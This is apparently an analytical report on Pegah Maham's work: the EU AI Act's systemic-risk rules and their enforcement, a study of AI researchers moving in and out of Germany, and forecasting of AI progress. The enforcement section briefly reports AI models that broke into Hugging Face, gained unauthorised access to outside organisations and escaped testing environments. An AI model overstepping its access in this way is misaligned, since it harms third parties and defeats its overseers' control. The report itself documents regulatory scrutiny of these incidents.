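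The law leaves most duties with the original provider even when another company changes the model. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases. This fits the brief's view of who can fix which problems.

The methods are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. This is the main difference from the November 2023 proposal, which would have placed no obligations on companies that didn't sign. Google, where Maham now works, has signed the code.

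The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that follows it identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces those that are not. Much of the judgement therefore remains with the company, so self-governance continues under the Act, but with supervision.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

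In the 2023 brief, a risk is systemic if it would remain even when models are reliable and nobody misuses them. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, depends less on the cause of the harm and has roughly three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which is close to the brief's point about flaws that pass from one model to many products.

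The code adds a list of risks that signatories must always assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes broader types of risk for this purpose, with examples including major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

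How well the brief's nine risks fit the legal definition is in several cases a matter of interpretation.

| Risk in the 2023 brief | Fit with the Act's definition | Among the code's four named risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and stereotypes | Doubtful: affects fundamental rights, but weaker models discriminate too | No |
| Misinformation and privacy violations | Doubtful: can harm health and rights, but weaker models also invent facts and leak data | No |
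| Accidents | Good if the accident depends on advanced capabilities | Partly, as loss of control |
| Cyber crime | Good for sophisticated attacks, weaker for ordinary fraud | Partly, as cyber offence |
| Biosecurity threats | Good | Yes, under CBRN |
| Politically motivated misuse | Good for large-scale manipulation and surveillance | Partly: manipulation, but not surveillance as such |
| Economic power centralisation and inequality | Doubtful: affects society, but market structure is a large part of the cause | No |
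| Ideological homogenisation | Doubtful: wide reach, but the cause is the developer's choice of values | No |
| Disruptions from outpaced adaptation | Arguable: job losses depend on capabilities, but also on the speed of adoption | No |

The code's named list includes none of the brief's three systemic risks. The risks it shares with the brief all come from the brief's unreliability and misuse categories. A provider may still have to consider the three systemic risks under the broader types, but the code does not require it to assess them in every case. Because the Act uses the term "systemic risk", a reader who knows the brief could easily think lawmakers had adopted its third category, when they mostly adopted parts of the other two.

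This choice has a reasonable defence. A provider can test whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, and withhold the model if it does, but it cannot test for an unequal distribution of income. It would also be strange to ask a dominant company to decide whether its own dominance is acceptable. Competition law and taxation are better suited to these problems. But addressing the harms Maham and Küspert called systemic then depends largely on policies outside these duties, including the ones they covered in one sentence.

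The named list does help with the Hugging Face break-in, which was hard to place on the brief's map. Loss of control and cyber offence are both on the list, so a signatory has to assess the danger whichever of the two categories it chooses.

The Act addresses discrimination mainly through its separate rules on high-risk AI systems, which require providers to look for and correct biases. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone those rules because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change the text of Articles 51 and 53.

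### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office does this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which seems few for checking the work of the largest AI companies.

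Küspert, who has expertise in these rules, became a fellow of the Mercator Kolleg after SNV and studied how to govern general-purpose AI globally. Her profile there does not list a position at the AI Office.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The channel for downstream companies is useful if the brief is right about the value chain, because a company that cannot repair a model can now at least report its provider. In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could even recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

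In the first serious test, the AI Office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This gives some support to the brief's warning about self-governance, since the break-in harmed another organisation and the regulator found voluntary disclosure insufficient. But this is one regulator's view of two companies, and it doesn't show that a legal duty would have prevented either incident.

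Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The difficulty is whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 55 does mention risks from a model's development, which helps the Commission's case. But the duties apply to providers of models on the EU market, and a company may be testing a model that it has not yet released. If the companies' lawyers win on this point, the Act will have a gap before release, when only the provider can address a flaw.

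By 6 December 2026 the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations that month.

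## Measuring AI talent and forecasting AI progress

Before the 2023 brief, Maham led *AI Talent Flows in Germany* (Maham, Heumann and colleagues, 2023), a study that traced the degrees and first jobs of doctoral students whose supervisors were leading AI researchers. SNV published the German version in December 2022 and the English one in January 2023. Its premise is that a country's ability to attract and keep AI researchers is a good indicator of its strength in AI. Most discussion of that strength concerned the United States and China, and there was little data on Europe.

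### How the study works

The team built its own dataset, starting with doctoral supervisors. It used publication records from 13 international AI conferences to identify 3,796 people worldwide who had published about a dozen or more papers there between 2012 and August 2022. The records often listed outdated workplaces, so the team looked up all 3,796 people by hand. It found 111 in Germany, nearly half of them in Saarbrücken, Munich or Tübingen, and could identify doctoral students for 90 of the 111.

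The team collected students' names from university and personal web pages, which listed 893 current students in 2022. To find earlier students, the team read archived copies of pages from 2015 and 2018 on the Internet Archive. These gave 806 names, 142 of which were also on the 2022 list, so the total was 1,557.

The team then searched for these people on LinkedIn and found profiles for 898 of them, or 58%. Many profiles were incomplete, so the results have different denominators. Of the profiles found, 727 listed a first degree. A total of 396 listed both a finished doctorate and a current employer, and 305 of those 396 also listed a first degree. Maham and colleagues had no information on citizenship, so they used the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin.

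### Who comes and who stays

Of the 727 people with a known first degree, 53% earned it outside Germany. Across all subjects, only about 12% of doctoral students at German universities were international. The first figure counts foreign degrees and the second counts foreign students, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain much of it. The result may not apply to AI doctorates in general, because the sample covers only the research groups of prominent supervisors.

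Nine percent of the students came from India, as many as from the other 26 EU countries combined. Another 7% came from China and 5% from Iran. Maham and colleagues found the low European share surprising because the EU funds many programmes that promote collaboration between researchers in its member countries.

Many of the foreign students came to Germany before their doctorate. In the sample, 47% took their first degree in Germany, while 68% of those with a known master's degree earned it there. A government that wants more foreign AI researchers should therefore probably pay attention to master's programmes as well as doctoral positions.

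On average, the graduates had finished their doctorates three years earlier, and 63% of the 396 still worked in Germany. Maham and colleagues report that 54% of those with a foreign first degree had stayed, compared with 69% of those with a German one. They cite a 2019 study by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET, which found that 82% of top international AI graduates in the United States still worked there five years after their doctorate. The American figure covers a longer period, so if anything the comparison favors Germany. But the United States is also a much larger job market, so a graduate can move from Boston to San Francisco without leaving the country, whereas a move from Munich to Zurich counts as leaving Germany.

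The main destinations were the United States (13% of the 396), Switzerland (7%) and the United Kingdom (5%). Switzerland attracted slightly more graduates than the 26 EU countries other than Germany combined. About 80% of the graduates in these three destinations worked for companies. The top four employers accounted for 58% of the graduates in the United States, 57% in the United Kingdom and 72% in Switzerland. The top four in Switzerland were Google, ETH Zurich, Meta and Apple. DeepMind, now part of Maham's employer, was among the leading employers in the United Kingdom. In Germany the top four employed only 28%, although Amazon was popular there too.

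### Is it a brain drain?

Maham and colleagues write that their data confirm the German debate about "brain drain". I think the study's numbers support a weaker claim.

Of the 305 graduates whose first degree and job were known, 153 had earned that degree at a German university and 199 now worked in Germany, a net gain of 46 people. This isn't a national balance, because the sample leaves out Germans who went abroad for their doctorate. The OECD reports that in 2022 more LinkedIn users with AI skills moved to Germany than left it. "Brain drain" therefore describes the flow to three rich countries better than Germany's overall position.

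How much a country loses when a researcher leaves is also debatable. Maham and colleagues stress that AI develops through networks that cross borders, so an emigrant may still work with German colleagues. Someone who joins Amazon's office in Germany, however, counts as retained, although the company is American.

### Weak points in the data

People who have a LinkedIn profile may differ from those who don't. Maham and colleagues checked for this as far as they could. For the 830 people without a known first degree, they used software from the French company Namsor to estimate origin from names. Adding these estimates barely changed the results, and China, India, Iran and Russia remained the main foreign countries of origin. The check is sensible but rough, since a student with a Turkish name may have grown up in Berlin.

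They acknowledge that they had no such check for destinations and employers. If university researchers use LinkedIn less than company employees do, the study overstates the share who went to work for companies. If people who return to China or Iran are less likely to keep a profile, the study undercounts them.

The choice of supervisors may also bias the results, because they all worked in Germany in August 2022. A professor who moved to Zurich in 2019 is not in the sample, and neither are most of that professor's former students, some of whom may have moved too. The study could therefore understate how many people leave.

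The retention figures also have a small flaw, because they count people with no known current employer as having left. The 54% is 86 out of 158 people, six of whom gave no current employer. Excluding those six raises the share to 57%. Among the 164 people with a German first degree, excluding the 11 with no known employer raises it from 69% to 74%. The gap between the groups grows slightly, from 15 to 17 percentage points, so the main finding still holds.

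The results for single countries are much less reliable. Maham and colleagues report that about 70% of graduates with a Chinese first degree left Germany, but this is 10 people out of 14. If two of them had stayed, the share would have been 57%. Treating the 14 as a random sample from a larger population, the writer of this report calculated a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 88% using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The table gives intervals calculated the same way for the other main groups.

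| Country of first degree | Graduates with a known job | Left Germany | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 153 | 40 | 26% | 20–34% |
| All other countries | 152 | 66 | 43% | 36–51% |
| Other EU countries | 30 | 12 | 40% | 25–58% |
| India | 28 | 14 | 50% | 33–67% |
| China | 14 | 10 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Iran | 12 | 2 | 17% | 5–45% |

The difference between graduates with German and foreign first degrees is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The contrast between China and Iran may also be real, but they are the extremes among several small groups, and extremes tend to look less extreme in a larger sample. Seven of the ten Chinese-educated graduates who left went to Switzerland, the United States or another EU country rather than home to China.

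The study has no data on why anyone moved. Its summary says the big technology companies offer high salaries and research budgets, which could lead readers to conclude that people moved for money. Visa rules, family, language or a shortage of permanent university jobs could matter as much, and each would call for a different policy. Maham and colleagues recommend interviews and surveys to find out why people moved.

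### interface's later studies

After Maham's study, her former think tank moved from studying a few hundred careers to analysing very large collections of online profiles. *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (Hemmen and Pal, 2024) examined the migration of AI professionals across countries. Laurenz Hemmen had also worked on the doctoral study. According to Euronews (2026), the paper found that many AI professionals leave Germany, mainly for the United States and the United Kingdom, and that France loses more than it gains. The German outflow thus has a similar direction to the one in Maham's study, though the population is much broader.

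Measuring a broader population requires deciding who counts as AI talent. In 2025, interface introduced a three-tier classification, which Pal, Schneider and Nurski (2025) used in *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* to compare workers with job vacancies. The lowest tier covers people with AI literacy, the middle tier covers software and data professionals, and the highest tier covers researchers and engineers who work on advanced AI. Only people in the highest tier resemble those Maham studied.

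In *Germany’s AI Divide*, which interface published in September 2026, Pal and Schneider (2026) count about 117,000 AI professionals in Germany, more than in any other EU country. Most of them are in the lower tiers, since interface's data include just over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in Germany, according to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*.

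Pal and Schneider mainly add a regional breakdown. Berlin has about 407 AI professionals per 100,000 inhabitants, nearly double Bavaria's density, although Bavaria has the most overall. In Berlin, 38% of the AI workforce took their first degree abroad, compared with under a quarter in North Rhine-Westphalia, the German state with the largest economy. Pal and Schneider conclude that foreign professionals mostly enter through start-up economies, and that getting them into the industrial states is a separate problem. They also find only about 3,500 AI professionals in healthcare, which the federal AI strategy treats as a priority.

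These studies have a different weakness from Maham's. A language model sorts the profiles into tiers, and it matched human classification in 80% of 100 test cases. Pal and Schneider argue that the errors matter little in aggregate. That is true if the errors cancel out, but they may not. When one tier is much smaller than the others, even a low error rate in the large tiers can wrongly add many people to it.

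Some of the yearly changes also look too large to come only from people moving or retraining. Science|Business reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65% in Germany in 2025 and fell by 45% in France. Changes in how people describe their jobs, or in how the model classifies them, could explain part of this. *Talent in, Talent out*, from interface, finds that Germany's share of locally trained AI professionals is rising, and this finding deserves similar caution.

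Pal and Schneider want Germany to judge its policy by how many foreign professionals remain after five years, instead of by how many visas it issues. This is a better measure, but their data cannot be used to trace individual careers between states or employers. Maham's smaller study could connect a person's first degree, doctorate and current job. A useful next study would do the same with a sample large enough to compare countries of origin.

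### Forecasting

Maham is also interested in how to measure and forecast progress in AI and its risks, according to her DLD speaker biography, *Pegah Maham*. MATS lists "Forecasting and Strategy" among her fields as a mentor. However, searches found no published forecast of hers, no entry in a forecasting tournament and no talk on forecasting. Her published work on the subject is mostly the discussion of other people's predictions in the 2023 brief.

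Maham and Küspert give three examples of AI progress that surprised experts. In early 2021 an Oxford computer scientist described understanding a story and answering questions about it as "nowhere near solved", but models could do it about two years later. In 2023 McKinsey's experts shortened several of their 2017 estimates of how long AI would take to reach certain skills, from decades to a few years. Professional forecasters expected AI to score 13% on a set of mathematical problems by mid-2022, but it scored 50%.

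The mathematics example is the strongest of these because the forecast had a number and a deadline, and its result is known. McKinsey's experts revised their prediction, which does not yet mean the earlier one failed. The Oxford remark describes the state of the field and includes no date.

The brief's footnote cites a 2021 post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, which predates the result, but his 2022 follow-up, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, confirms the figures. The forecasters competed for prize money by giving probability distributions for four benchmarks. When they made their predictions, the best score on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, was 6.9%. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution.

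Researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the forecast came due, so a slightly earlier deadline would have made the forecasters look better. The contest's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a prediction without that limit, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

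The forecasts covered a small set of benchmarks. Capability improved faster than the forecasters expected on MATH, a broad set of exam questions and video recognition, but progress was somewhat slower than expected on a robustness test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. It is a pity that the brief leaves out the robustness result, because it would have helped the argument about unreliability.

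Maham and Küspert conclude from the failed predictions that policymakers should avoid "overfitting to the concerns of today", borrowing a statistical term for a model that matches old data so closely that it does badly on new data. If professionals with money at stake can miss by almost 38 percentage points within a year, lawmakers should expect surprises and write rules that they can adjust. The AI Act's computing threshold is one such rule, because the European Commission has the power to change it.

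The errors do not support any particular forecast. Forecasters who were too cautious once may overcorrect, and a high score on competition problems is weak evidence of when a model could help someone build a weapon or run a power grid safely. Greater uncertainty makes both slow and fast progress more plausible. Maham and Küspert accept that predictions can't be certain but consider them necessary for policy, which makes the lack of probabilities in their map more noticeable.

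Results on mathematics have since kept improving. The best score on MATH had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a forecasting question that closed then.

Steinhardt responded to the missed forecasts by publishing predictions for the following year, which he then checked in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. Maham and Küspert could have done something similar for parts of their map, for example by estimating the probability of a documented AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure by a given year. Readers could then have used events to check how well the two had judged the risks.
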